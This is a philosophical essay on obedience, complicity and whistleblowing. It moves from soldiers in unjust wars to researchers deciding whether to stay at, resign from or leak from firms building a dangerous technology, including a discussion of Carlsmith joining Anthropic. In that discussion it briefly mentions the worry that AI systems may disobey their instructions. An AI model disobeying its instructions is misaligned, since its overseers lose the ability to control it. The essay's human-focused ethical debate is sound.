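Renzo and McMahan both think a soldier who knows his war is unjust should refuse to fight. If the soldier is unsure, Renzo thinks he should fight, while McMahan thinks his doubt counts against fighting because killing is normally worse than failing to prevent deaths.

Renzo also considers the victims of unjust wars. As Christiano summarises the argument, legitimate states are less likely than others to start unjustified wars, so even foreigners benefit when such states have authority over war. Christiano asks why the only comparison should be with a world where states cannot order their citizens to fight at all, since foreigners might do better still if states had authority to order just wars but not unjust ones. Renzo answers that citizens would then have to decide whether each order was correct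 before they knew whether it bound them, which would defeat the purpose of having an authority.

### The symposium of September 2025

Christiano, Kutz and Estlund responded to Renzo in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*. Two of them worried, for opposite reasons, about how confident a soldier must be before he may disobey.

Christiano thinks Renzo's standard for refusing may be too easy to meet. Suppose most citizens believe that a probable future attack justifies striking first, while a minority would strike only if the attack were nearly certain. After a long and honest debate, the majority wins. People on both sides have good reasons and are confident, so Renzo seems to allow the whole minority to refuse. Christiano thinks the minority still have a duty to their fellow citizens to take part. He thinks they also have a duty not to take part, owed to the people they would attack,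 and he sees no way to rank the two duties.

Kutz thinks soldiers will hardly ever reach the threshold for disobeying. He argues that in a generally just state the government has an answer to every criticism, and that nearly every war is open to dispute, except those in direct defence of the homeland. A soldier can always find enough support for the official case to go on obeying, so in practice Renzo's theory amounts to Walzer's. Renzo replies that the threshold should be "suitably robust" but does not say how high, which leaves both worries unanswered.

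Kutz also tells a story about Jose, a volunteer who hears the public debate about a war, accepts his government's case and fights by the rules. Years later Jose agrees that the war was unjust and rested on lies. He meets Hana, a villager whose husband died because of what he did. If Renzo is right, Jose could tell her that he was justified and that she should take her objections to the president. Kutz thinks Jose plainly cannot say that. Kutz concludes that Jose had both a duty to obey and a duty to resist, that neither outranked the other, and that Jose would have done wrong whatever he chose.

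Renzo answers that regret and apology don't require wrongdoing. He cites Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who causes a death through no fault of his own but still has reason to apologise. He also proposes testing for a true dilemma by asking whether both sides would have a legitimate complaint. Hana would have one, but Jose's fellow citizens could hardly complain that he refused an order when he was confident that it was seriously unjust.

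The test works less well against Christiano. On his account, the majority would complain that the minority had put its own judgment above everyone's equal vote, and whether that complaint is legitimate is what is in dispute. Kutz's story may be less of a problem for Renzo than it seems. If Jose's own leaders told the lies, they did not act in good faith, so by Renzo's standard their order never bound him.

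Estlund's main objection is that Renzo sets the same threshold of confidence for a soldier to disobey, however small or large the injustice. Suppose a soldier has good reason to believe that obeying would help bring about the collapse of civilisation, but his confidence falls just short of the threshold. Renzo seems to say he must obey, and Estlund thinks nobody should accept that.

Renzo points out that some wars might be necessary to *prevent* the collapse of civilisation. If orders stopped binding people whenever there was some reason to fear a grave injustice, states could not rely on anyone to fight those wars. This is a good reply when the army has to act at once. It's weaker when there is time to pause and investigate, because a false alarm would then only cause a delay.

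Estlund also argues that revisionists such as McMahan already rely on authority without noticing. He imagines an unjust invader with a million soldiers, most of them forced to fight. Over the whole war they kill or severely injure about 450,000 people. At any given moment hardly any of them is about to harm anyone, so the ordinary rules of self-defence would rarely allow the defenders to shoot. Most people think the defenders may fight anyway, but Estlund doubts that a vigilante without orders may shoot the same soldiers. If he is right, orders sometimes make permissible a killing that would otherwise be wrong.

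Renzo replies that soldiers might need orders to be permitted to fight, without those orders being a reason to fight. In many countries you have to be 18 to drink, but being 18 is not a reason to drink. People's interest in governing themselves is what justifies national defence. Disobedience does not in itself harm anyone, so obedience has no similar value to weigh against innocent lives.

### What an employer can claim

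None of these arguments gives a company authority of its own. A legislature can claim that citizens elected it and that it tried to decide justly, but a company's board usually answers to its owners. By Estlund's standard, the board's decisions look more like the vote on whether people would *like* the defendant in prison than like a trial. The exception is a firm where someone is responsible for asking whether the project wrongs outsiders and has the power to stop it, though the outsiders still have no vote.

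Being useful doesn't give a company authority either. Renzo imagines a mob family that feeds the poor and protects a city from other criminals. The residents may sometimes have good reasons to do as it says, but it has no right to their obedience. A lawful company is very different from a mob, but its right to give instructions must also come from something other than the value of its products.

One argument for doing one's assigned part comes from the employee's promise. She agreed to do certain work for pay, and her colleagues plan around her. This gives her a real duty that outweighs ordinary preferences, so she shouldn't abandon a project halfway through because it bores her or because she would have designed it differently.

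One of Renzo's examples shows the limits of such a duty. You promise a friend to turn on his garden irrigation while he is away, but as you reach for the switch, you realise that turning it on will electrocute his neighbour. The promise gave you a duty, but your duty not to kill her overrides it. If you had known about the wiring when you made the promise, it would have created no duty, because nobody can bind himself to do what he knows is gravely wrong.

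The same distinction applies to the researcher in the four-firm example. If she learned about the 20% risk only after she joined, her contract bound her to the work, but the danger now overrides it. She may still owe the firm notice, an apology or a handover of the harmless parts of her work. If she already knew when she signed that the work would be gravely wrong, the contract never obliged her to do it. Her promise does not justify carrying on in either case.

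She needs to be confident that it is seriously unjust to impose a 20% risk of disaster on a million people who have not agreed to it, and that her own work helps to impose it. She does not have to believe that the disaster will happen, and at 20% it probably won't. There is no exact point at which a harm becomes grave enough to cancel a promise, but a product that will merely annoy its users doesn't release her from hers. Whether she is released depends on how bad the harm is, how likely it is, and how directly her task contributes to it.

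Renzo says unsure citizens should obey, partly because a legitimate state is usually better placed to judge. An unsure employee's managers may well know more about the technology than she does, which is a reason to listen to them. But they also profit from going ahead, and Renzo says people should scrutinise an authority more closely when it may be biased and the stakes are high. So she owes her employer less deference than an unsure soldier owes a decent state.

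Contracts also bind employees less than they might seem to. Most employees can resign, so a promise to work for a firm is at most a reason to serve out the notice period, and a grave enough danger can override even that. But a promise of confidentiality often continues after the job ends, so it can be a reason not to leak even when the employee has no obligation to stay.

A professional role can also justify leaving certain questions to other people. A defence lawyer who believes her client is guilty may still argue for him, because a prosecutor argues the other side and a court decides. A researcher might say that her job is to build the system and that others will decide whether it is safe. This is a good answer if those others exist, have the information they need and can stop the project. In the four-firm example, no one can stop all four firms, so the researcher has nobody to leave the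 decision to. Roles can also require disobedience. A safety tester whose manager tells her to tone down her results would fail in her role if she complied.

### When a democratic state licenses or orders the project

A licence permits a firm to go ahead, but it does not give anyone a duty to work there. As Renzo's point about the drinking age shows, permission to do something is not a reason to do it. But if a regulator granted the licence after examining the danger in public with full information, a researcher who disagrees has some reason to doubt her own estimate of the danger. If the legislature has never passed a law on the subject, the firm cannot claim that the public approved the risk.

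An order is more serious. Suppose the legislature, after an open debate, orders a firm to build the technology because a hostile country is building it too. An official inquiry estimates the risk of disaster at 1%, and the legislature judges that acceptable. The researcher estimates it at 20%, and she is right. On Estlund's view, the order can still have authority if 1% was a reasonable conclusion from the evidence. On Renzo's view, she should refuse if she is justifiably confident that the order is seriously unjust, and otherwise do her part. If officials reached 1% by hiding test results, Estlund and Renzo would both say that the order binds no one.

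But an order to a firm is not an order to each of its employees. Unless the state imposes conscription, a researcher who resigns disobeys nobody. Estlund's worry about jailers who all resign would arise only if so many researchers left that the state could not carry out its decision.

A state's authority also covers only the people who are subject to it. Renzo says an order to dispose of toxic waste in a way that harms people in a neighbouring country raises the same problem as an order to fight an unjust war. He adds that even when the waste would harm people at home, their fellow citizens would not insist that someone obey the order if that person was confident it was mistaken. If a technology could kill people anywhere in the world, most of those at risk live outside the country that voted to approve it, and that vote gives them no duty to accept the danger.

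## The case for taking part in order to do good from inside

A researcher who knows that her project endangers people might justify staying if her own work reduces the danger, but she can't justify it by pointing to her orders or her contract. Victor Tadros defends a similar argument for soldiers in *Unjust Wars Worth Fighting For*. He agrees with McMahan that an order can't normally make a wrongful act permissible, but he thinks we have to judge each person's acts by what that person could have done instead. A president can decide whether there will be a war, while a soldier can usually decide only whether to take part. So a fact that makes the president's decision wrong may give the soldier no reason to stay at home.

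### Three ways in which a war can be unjust

Tadros tests this on the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which people have called unjust because of its cause, its casualties and its cost.

Suppose the governments that invaded Iraq only wanted cheap oil. Tadros thinks a good result justifies an act only if it was among the agent's reasons for acting. If so, these leaders acted wrongly even if the invasion also stopped the Iraqi government from murdering its citizens. Frances Kamm disagrees and thinks the good result could be enough. But even if Tadros is right about the leaders, a soldier need not share their motives. Tadros imagines that Harry is trying to kill James. Debbie attacks Harry because she hates him, and doesn't care what happens to James. If you can save James only by helping Debbie, you may help her, because you are protecting James and Harry has made himself liable to be harmed. Similarly,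 a soldier could fight to protect Iraqi civilians under leaders who only wanted oil.

This argument works only if some good aim could have justified the war. An army that invades a peaceful neighbour has no such aim, and a soldier's good intentions can't supply one. Tadros therefore disagrees with McMahan less than the title of his paper suggests, since McMahan's argument is about wars without a just cause. Leaders' bad motives can also change how they fight. If they guard the oil fields instead of the civilians, a soldier who helps them does less good and more harm.

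Tadros thinks the strongest objection to the Iraq war is that it killed too many people for what it achieved. He includes many of the deaths that insurgents caused, because the invasion gave them a new opportunity to kill. But once the war had begun, one soldier could not stop it or keep the invaders from winning. At most, the soldier could help them win sooner, and a quick victory would probably kill fewer people than a slow one.

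Suppose a war would save 10,000 people but kill 30,000 innocent people, so no leader should start it. One soldier's service would shorten the war enough to prevent 20 of those deaths, but he would accidentally kill 3 bystanders who would otherwise have lived. If he stays at home, the war still happens and 17 more people die, so his contribution is proportionate even though the war is not.

The families of the three bystanders could reply that their relatives would be alive if he had stayed at home. Tadros answers that when the soldier decided to take part, he may have improved every civilian's chances of survival, including those of the people he later killed. This might be true of an infantryman who could be sent anywhere. It is harder to believe of a pilot whose target is next to a block of flats, since the people in the flats would have been safer without him. Tadros says a full analysis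 is beyond the scope of his paper.

He also considers the objection that an easy victory encourages the next unjust war. He accepts that a more decisive victory in Iraq might have made a war with Iran more likely. However, if a soldier stays at home so that mounting casualties will turn the public against war, he uses the deaths of some people as a means of protecting others. Tadros compares him to a doctor who leaves a patient untreated to study the disease. But Tadros sees little wrong with a soldier staying at home to leave the army with less capacity for future wars.

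The third complaint is that a humanitarian war might save more people than it kills and still be wrong, because the same money could have saved far more people in other ways. Tadros cites an estimate by Benjamin Valentino that medical aid saves about 3,000 times as many lives per dollar as military intervention. But a soldier who refuses to fight does not move the army's budget into medical aid. Unless the government would spend the money on aid instead, stopping such a war would leave people worse off.

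Tadros uses the case of Derek to explain why we might want someone to do wrong. Derek is a racist who can save 50 white people, 50 non-white people, or both groups by giving up his foot. He may keep his foot and save nobody. If he gives it up, he must save all 100, because saving the second group requires no further sacrifice. But if he is only willing to save the white people, we should encourage him to do so, because we can only choose between 50 survivors and none, even though he could save everyone.

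### From soldiers to researchers

The point about motives applies well to the four firms. The executives may want profits, but a researcher can work there to prevent the disaster. By Tadros's standard, that must actually be her reason for working there. If she stays for the salary, she can't justify staying by saying afterwards that her work happened to make people safer. The people at risk might still want her to stay, just as the 50 would want Derek to save them.

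The point about casualties applies only in part, because a soldier who hastens victory helps to end the killing, while a researcher who speeds up her firm's work may only bring the disaster closer. So the argument can support someone whose work lowers the 20% risk, but not a colleague who only makes the system more powerful.

The complaint about money applies to her more than Tadros's discussion suggests. Her working life is the one resource she controls, since she can't redirect her firm's budget. If she would do more good at a regulator or a university, she wastes that resource by staying.

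### Steinhoff's brutal rescuers

Steinhoff (2012), in *The Moral Equality of Modern Combatants and the Myth of Justified War*, also argues that some people who fight in an unjustified war have a right to fight. He points out that soldiers on the justified side of a modern war kill bystanders too. Those bystanders have a right not to be killed, so the soldiers wrong them even if killing them is the lesser evil. Steinhoff concludes that these soldiers are liable to attack and that their enemies may shoot them to protect the bystanders.

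McMahan replies that people who act with justification are not liable. Steinhoff answers by citing American tort law, which governs when one person must compensate another. Someone who kills an innocent person to save several others may still owe damages to the victim's family. But the legal scholar George Christie can't imagine an American court demanding damages from an innocent person who shot an attacker to save his own life. This is some evidence that a justified killer can still wrong his victim. Owing money is very different from being liable to be killed, though, so this evidence doesn't settle the dispute.

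Another philosopher, Helen Frowe, objects that soldiers can't justify fighting as the defence of bystanders when their own wrongful attack put those bystanders in danger. Steinhoff says that a soldier who joined later did not start the war and can't end it by surrendering. Even if he is right, the permission he defends is narrow. It might allow a soldier to shoot down a plane that is about to bomb a village, but not to capture the next town.

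Steinhoff's other argument is more useful to someone who wants to do good from inside. A is trying to murder B. C can't stop A alone, but she can call on D, E and F, who are known for their brutality and will hurt A far more than they need to. Their attack will be impermissible. Steinhoff thinks that C may still call them, and may even join in, if:

- what they do to A is much less bad than B's death;
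- C has no other way to help B;
- her joining in makes the rescue more likely to succeed;
- she doesn't make the attack more brutal, though he allows some exceptions to this.

Steinhoff applies the same reasoning to the Second World War. He thinks Britain's war against Germany was unjustified the way Britain fought it, because Britain bombed civilians indiscriminately and fought partly to keep its empire. But he thinks British soldiers were justified in taking part.

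C's case is convincing, but partly because the excessive force falls on A, who is trying to murder someone, whereas the million people in the four-firm example have attacked nobody. To make the cases more alike, suppose that D, E and F are about to drive through a crowd to reach B. C can't stop them, but she could take the wheel and hit fewer people. She may well be permitted to drive because the crowd is safer with her at the wheel, not because the others are on their way to a rescue.

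### George the chemist

In *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), Smart and Williams debate whether the right act is always the one with the best consequences overall, which is roughly what utilitarians believe. Bernard Williams, who argues against it, gives the example of George, which the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* sets out for students. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and can't find work, and his wife has to earn the family's living, which puts a damaging strain on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George refuses because he opposes chemical warfare. The older chemist replies that the work will go on without him and that a keener chemist will get the job.

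A utilitarian would tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of course notes, divides Williams's criticism of this reasoning into two parts. The first is that it makes people responsible for too much, including what others do. If George refuses, a utilitarian holds him responsible for the extra weapons the keener man develops. The second, which Williams emphasises more, is that nobody can think this way and keep their integrity.

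Integrity here means living by the commitments that matter most to you. George's opposition to these weapons is part of how he understands his life. A utilitarian treats it as one preference among many, and expects him to drop it as soon as other people's plans change which choice has the best outcome. The utilitarian could include George's misery in the calculation, which might then favour refusing. But if taking the job is right, his misery is a mistaken reaction that he ought to get over. Counting the misery also misunderstands his reason for refusing, which is that he thinks the work is wrong. He is miserable because of that belief.

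This is a good argument that George *may* refuse, but it doesn't show that he must. It is also a weak objection to a chemist who hates the weapons just as much and takes the job to slow them down. A researcher whose deepest commitment is to prevent the disaster might keep her integrity by staying. Victims of the keener chemist's weapons could fairly ask why George's view of himself mattered more than their lives.

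George is also a poor model for someone who wants to do good from inside, because he helps only by being worse at the job than his rival. To make a real difference, he would have to work slowly on purpose while taking the pay, which is close to sabotage. Someone hired to find dangerous faults, however, can do good by doing her job well, without deceiving anyone.

### Carlsmith's reasons for going to Anthropic

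When Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, he wrote that private companies should never be able to put everyone's life at risk, and that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He added that Anthropic might play an important part in human extinction and that everyone who works there should face that possibility.

He was joining to help write the document that describes how Claude, Anthropic's AI system, should behave. He considers the objection that most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. He gives this some weight, but thinks an obedient system could also cause a catastrophe if its instructions were badly written, as King Midas's wish did. The instructions could also affect how easily people could misuse AI to seize power. He also expected to learn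 a lot by working at an AI company after years of writing about them from a distance.

He tentatively thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, because it can study the most advanced systems from inside, publish evidence of dangerous behaviour and support regulation with the credibility of an industry leader. He thinks these benefits outweigh its part in speeding up the AI race, though he is less sure than he would like to be.

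He then says that this is not decisive, because even if Anthropic did more harm than good, it could still be right for him to work there as long as his own work did more good than harm. He initially presumes that it would not, since a new employee usually helps an organisation push the world harder in the direction it already pushes. If the organisation is harmful, she should expect to be harmful too, unless something particular about her work pushes the other way.

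A person can do good by working at a firm that does harm overall. Suppose that 480 of a firm's researchers each raise the chance of disaster by 0.001 percentage points, and the other 20 each lower it by 0.01 points. The firm raises the chance by 0.48 − 0.20 = 0.28 points, so the world would be better off without it. But without those 20 people, the firm would raise it by 0.48 points. However, many of the 480 may believe they are among the 20.

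Even if taking the job has good consequences, it might not be permissible. Carlsmith thinks that depends partly on whether he should choose as he would want everyone in his position to choose, a question he doesn't try to settle. He relies instead on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows, including Evan Hubinger, are right to work on safety at AI companies. The post gives no argument that would persuade someone who thinks Hubinger should leave.

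Carlsmith also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which he wrote as an Anthropic employee, he lists several reasons why a company might do so. One is that it has decided not to be the one that destroys humanity, even if someone else is going to do it anyway. This is close to George's reason for turning down the job. If it can be a good reason for a company to stop, it can also be one for an employee to leave.

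### What the critics say

Greg Colbourn, commenting under Carlsmith's post, said it was "a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic" but reached the opposite conclusion. He thought Carlsmith was straining to justify something he knew to be wrong. The philosopher Richard Chappell replied that Carlsmith probably just disagreed with Colbourn about which arguments were stronger. Neither of them can know what Carlsmith was thinking, and even if he was rationalising, his conclusion could still be correct.

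Colbourn also quoted a more useful criticism from an automated review of the post, that people who worry about safety might systematically arrive at similar justifications for joining companies they think could destroy the world. This could happen even if they were all honest. Suppose 100 people consider joining a firm where none of them would make a difference. Half overestimate their effect and half underestimate it, and the 50 who overestimate it take the job. Everyone who joins sincerely but wrongly believes she is doing good. Salaries, shares and admired colleagues would make the error worse.

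Carlsmith takes some precautions against bias. He published his main views before he joined the company, plans to keep talking to people who disagree with it, and tries to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see its shares lose value. These steps should help, although he admits that some risk remains.

Another complaint is that worried employees make a company look more trustworthy than it is. In an older post, *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Remmelt Ellen argues that a serious-looking safety team helps a company recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers. He adds that methods for making a system safer can also make it easier to sell, and that managers under competitive pressure can move safety researchers to other work.

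Carlsmith accepts that joining Anthropic sends a signal. Part of the signal is accurate, since he thinks better of Anthropic's attitude to safety than of some competitors'. He wrote the post partly to explain the limits of his endorsement. But many more people will hear that a well-known critic of AI has joined Anthropic than will read his reservations.

One person who replied to Ellen argued that if safety-minded people turn down these jobs, less skilled and less worried people will take them, and the company will advertise its commitment to safety anyway. Worried employees can also gradually change what their colleagues believe. This could well be true, but it makes the problem of credibility harder to dismiss, because someone respected enough to change minds inside the company probably also reassures people outside it.

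Colbourn suggested that Carlsmith should oppose the companies from outside, as a lobbyist, diplomat or public speaker working for an international treaty. He said that Carlsmith had completely ignored this option, which isn't quite fair, because Carlsmith does discuss working for restraint. Carlsmith replies that restraint mostly gives people time to learn how to make AI safe, so somebody has to do that research. He adds that companies can promote restraint themselves, for example by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation.

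But Carlsmith says that much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, and he chooses not to explain his thinking on that. Readers can see why working inside might be useful, but not why it would be more useful for him than campaigning for a treaty.

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 gives some idea of what a former insider can achieve. He had spent three years on AI training research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Fortune (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders already supported regulation, so this doesn't show that Coxon changed his mind. Coxon's years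 inside the companies probably helped him get a hearing, which is a point in favour of having worked there, but a person can resign from a company in protest only once. Staying does not always mean keeping quiet, since two people who still worked at Anthropic also agreed with him in public.

### When the sum changes sign

In the four-firm example, the risk stayed at 20% as long as any firm carried on. Suppose instead that one researcher's safety work inside a firm can lower it slightly, from 20% to 19.99%. That reduction of 0.01 percentage points would save 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 lives in expectation, which is more good than most people do in a whole career.

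Her presence may also raise the risk, for example if her reputation helps the firm hire better engineers or persuades a politician that the firm needs no regulation. If this adds 0.02 points to the risk, it causes 200 more deaths in expectation, and she does more harm than good.

| Her effect on the chance of disaster | Lowers it by | Raises it by | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work with no side effects | 0.01 points | 0 | 100 saved |
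| The same work, and she lends the firm credibility | 0.01 points | 0.02 points | 100 lost |
| Three times as much safety work, with the same side effect | 0.03 points | 0.02 points | 100 saved |

She won't know these figures. Suppose she is sure of the benefit but thinks the side effect has a probability *p* of being real. Her expected effect is 100 − 200*p* lives saved. She does good on average if *p* is below one half and harm if it is above. So she could be right about the value of her research and still be wrong to stay, because she misjudged how politicians would react to it.

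The figures should also measure the difference she makes compared with whoever would replace her. If a competent replacement would have lowered the risk by 0.008 points, she adds only 0.002 points, or 20 lives. And if she could lower it by 0.015 points from outside, she would save 150 lives there, so staying would be the worse choice even if it had no side effects.

The last row of the table raises a moral problem that the total doesn't show. Her work is expected to save 300 people and cause 200 deaths, and most people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. Tadros's point about prospects helps her more than it helps the soldier. The same million people face the same disaster, and her work lowers the chance of it from 20% to 19.99% for all of them. None of them would be safer if she left. She could not say this if her work made the disaster less likely in one country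 and more likely in another.

### When to stay and when to leave

Someone who wants to justify taking part should rely on five conditions. Each can stop being true while she is in the job, and there are usually signs when one does.

1. **Her own tasks reduce the danger.** It isn't enough that the firm also employs people who reduce it. This condition has failed if her managers have moved her to ordinary product work, or if she can't name a decision that her findings changed in the past year. Ellen repeats an unconfirmed, second-hand story that managers at Google made safety researchers spend some of their hours getting a product ready for launch.
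2. **She does more to reduce the danger than to increase it.** She should worry if the firm cites her work to lawmakers as a reason not to regulate it, or uses her methods mainly to release dangerous systems sooner.
3. **She couldn't do more good elsewhere.** Carlsmith thinks that this is the most likely reason he would leave. A serious offer from a regulator or an independent laboratory should make her compare the two jobs again, even if nothing at the firm has changed.
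4. **She can speak honestly about the danger.** Before joining, Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that he needs approval only for writing about his work there, and can otherwise write freely if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He says that he would have a strong reason to leave if he found he couldn't do the public writing he wants to do. A less obvious sign is that she has started leaving out things she believes because her colleagues would dislike them.
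5. **The good she does doesn't depend on the firm making a sacrifice that it probably won't make.** Carlsmith is wary of plans that rely on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling cost to its business. If the firm reaches a level of danger at which it had promised to stop, and carries on, she should no longer count on its promises.

The fifth condition is hard to check if the firm has never said when it would stop. Carlsmith's post does not specify what would make it a good idea for Anthropic to drop out of the race, and Michael Dickens asked him about this. *What could be more topical on the EAF* includes the complaint that Anthropic has no clear procedure for deciding to halt.

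The researcher is badly placed to judge whether these conditions hold, because she likes her colleagues, needs her salary and would have to admit to a mistake. She could make the judgement easier by writing down, before she starts, what would make her leave. A specific criterion, such as "if none of my test results has delayed or changed a release by next June", is better than "if the firm becomes reckless", because she could always tell herself that the firm hasn't become reckless. She could give a copy to a friend who has no stake in the firm, and save enough to live on for a few months. If June comes and she is explaining to the friend why the criterion was unfair, she should probably leave.

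## The case for leaking, and its conditions

Suppose that by June none of the researcher's test results has delayed or changed a release, and she resigns. Her firm hires someone else and the risk stays at 20%. But suppose she also has a report in which the firm's own safety team put the chance of disaster at 20%. Executives at all four firms have seen similar figures, but none of them has told the public or any government, and no law requires them to. If she gave the report to a newspaper, legislators in several countries might use it to make all four firms stop.

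The main attraction of leaking is that it informs people who could act on all four firms together, while her resignation affects one firm slightly. But a leak breaks her promise of confidentiality, which her colleagues relied on when they spoke freely in front of her.

A leak can influence the collective decision only if it reveals something new. Some AI researchers already say publicly that the risk is above 10%, so one more opinion would add little. A firm's own estimate might add more, because the firm can't easily dismiss it as an outsider's guess. Proof that executives who publicly oppose a halt would privately accept one might also add more, since each firm hesitates to stop partly because it expects the others to carry on. Someone who could have the same effect by speaking in her own words has no need to leak.

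### Leaking to prevent harm

The business ethicist Richard De George worked out what The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* describes as the standard framework in his field. It has five conditions:

1. The firm's product or policy will do serious harm to employees or the public.
2. The employee has told her immediate superior about the danger.
3. If her superior did nothing effective, she has tried the firm's other channels, up to the board if necessary.
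4. She has evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial person that she is right.
5. She has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary changes, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

She *may* go public if the first three hold, and she *must* if all five do.

None of these conditions requires a broken law, so the framework also applies to legal dangers. The first condition is slightly awkward for the researcher, because at a 20% risk her firm's product probably won't kill anyone. But we would not let a company sell a boiler with a one-in-five chance of destroying a city, so it makes sense to count a serious risk as a serious harm. If she has also gone to her manager and the board, it is permissible for her to leak.

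Whether she must leak depends on the fifth condition. If she has only a 2% chance of bringing about an agreement, she has no good reason to expect the necessary changes, so De George would seem to release her from the duty to leak. This is an odd result for a collective problem, because the more firms there are, the less likely it is that one leak will stop them all, and the weaker every insider's duty becomes. It would be better to weigh the chance of success against what is at stake, and a 2% chance of removing the whole danger could be worth a great deal.

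The harm she risks is a better reason to doubt that she must leak, though a duty can require sacrifice. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, notes that employers demote, bully and dismiss whistleblowers and that some whistleblowers go to prison, which makes it tempting to see whistleblowing as more than duty requires. A senior researcher with savings has less of an excuse for staying silent than a junior colleague whose visa depends on the job.

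### Speaking to end one's own part in the wrong

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Davis (1996) argues that the standard theory doesn't fit what we know about real whistleblowers. His main case is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger. Boisjoly opposed the launch in January 1986 because he feared that seals in the rockets would fail in the cold. His managers overruled him, and seven astronauts died. He later testified to a presidential commission, too late to save them.

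Davis thinks a duty to prevent harm can't explain why Boisjoly should have testified, and derives the duty to testify from complicity instead. He observes that whistleblowers are usually "deeply involved in the activity they reveal" (reproduced in *Whistleblowing*, Oxford University Press). In his view, an insider must speak if she justifiably and correctly believes that her organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that her own work will contribute to the wrong if she keeps quiet.

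A defender of the standard theory could reply that Boisjoly's testimony might have prevented the *next* accident. That seems right, and it makes the case less damaging to that theory than Davis suggests. But Davis's theory has clear advantages for the researcher. It requires the wrong to be a moral one, so it can apply even though her firm has broken no rule. It also doesn't require her to have much chance of success. Of all the theories, it is the most likely to imply that she must speak.

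It is less clear that leaking would end her part in the wrong. If she designed the system, the firm will go on using her work after she resigns, which is a reason to think resigning isn't enough. But the firm will also go on using it after she leaks, unless the leak stops the project, so she may disown her contribution without withdrawing it.

Suppose a cleaner finds the same report on a desk. He contributed almost nothing to the project, so under Davis's theory he has hardly any duty to disclose it. Yet his leak would protect as many people as hers. The researcher's involvement may give her an extra reason to speak, but the main reason to release this report must be that it could save people.

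### A duty owed inside the organisation

The political philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola study what members of an organisation owe one another. Their *Theories of whistleblowing* (2019) contrasts the view that whistleblowing is an extraordinary act of conscience and a last resort with the view that it is an ordinary duty that helps an organisation to correct itself. Their book, *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, argues that nobody has a duty to blow the whistle as an individual act of dissent, although doing so can be praiseworthy. It treats the duty as part of an institution's practices of public accountability.

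In a well-run laboratory, a tester who discovers that a colleague has falsified a result would report it as part of her job. She wouldn't need to be a hero, and her managers would owe her an answer. This is why Bocchiola and Ceva, in *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within*, give the institution's own members primary responsibility for oversight.

This theory works well for falsified results but badly for the four firms. Ceva and Bocchiola focus mainly on corruption, fraud and abuses of power, in which someone misuses a position. The executives at the four firms may be doing exactly what the owners appointed them to do. If nobody has broken a rule or misused an office, the researcher has a duty to report her findings internally, but the theory gives her little reason to leak them. That changes if the firm promised to stop at a certain level of danger and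 then carried on, because its officers would be accountable for that commitment.

*Whistleblowing and Complicity in Normative Theorizing on Political Corruption* (2023) objects to a related account of corruption by Ceva and Ferretti, arguing that disclosure should be a last resort and not a common way of holding people to account. The objection is strongest against disclosure to outsiders. A firm can make internal reporting routine without encouraging staff to send documents to newspapers, and if internal reports work, fewer people will want to leak.

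### Who checks the leaker?

The most careful work on leaking to the public concerns governments. In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, Delmas (2015) asks what is wrong with disclosing classified information, and doesn't think a broken promise is a sufficient answer. The weight of a promise of secrecy, like that of the promise to turn on a friend's irrigation, depends partly on what was promised.

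Delmas thinks the real wrong is a kind of vigilantism. In a democracy, citizens decide together who holds which powers, including the power to keep secrets. A leaker crosses that boundary on her own authority in order to challenge how the state uses its power. Delmas thinks this can still be justified, other things being equal, under three conditions:

- The state is hiding serious wrongdoing, or a policy that the public ought to know about and debate.
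- The leaker has tried lawful means first, unless she has reason to think they would be useless.
- She takes serious precautions against harm, for example by editing the documents and choosing carefully who receives them.

The first condition explicitly covers secrets about lawful conduct. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an American army analyst, leaked documents that included a count of the dead in Iraq and Afghanistan. There was nothing wrong with counting the dead, but the White House had denied having the figures, and the public needed them to judge the wars. The report on the 20% risk looks similar, because people can't decide whether to allow a danger if the only people who have measured it keep quiet.

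The political theorist Rahul Sagar is more restrictive. Aftergood's (2014) review of Sagar's book *Secrets and Leaks* lists his conditions. A leak must reveal an abuse of public authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence, pose no disproportionate threat to public safety, be as limited as possible, and be made openly. The researcher does not meet the first condition, because a private firm that breaks no rule abuses no public authority.

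This part of Sagar's test seems too narrow. In *Democratic Platitudes*, Sagar reports a similar dispute over Edward Snowden, who revealed mass surveillance by the American government in 2013. Some conservatives complained that Snowden had exposed lawful programmes, and the legal scholar Stephen Vladeck replied that they were confusing what is legal with what is moral. Vladeck's reply is even stronger when the technology is so new that legislators haven't yet made rules about it, and a leak may be how they learn that they need to.

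A firm also has a weaker claim to its secrets than a democratic state does. Voters never gave the board the power to hide a danger to a million people, so the researcher takes no power from them by revealing it. She may break a trade secrets law that an elected legislature passed, and that counts against her. But she decides only that the public and its representatives should see the report, and she leaves the decision about the project to them.

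Even that gives her considerable power, because she chooses what they see. If she leaks the estimate of 20% and leaves out a colleague's memo arguing for 1%, she misleads people with a genuine document. Sagar worries that when officials do this to each other, the public ends up watching "a battle of leaks and counterleaks", as Aftergood quotes him, and can't tell which disclosures are reliable. He calls leaking "bitter medicine" but thinks we need it because we have no better way to discover hidden abuses. The researcher can reduce the risk of misleading people by including the best internal argument against her own view.

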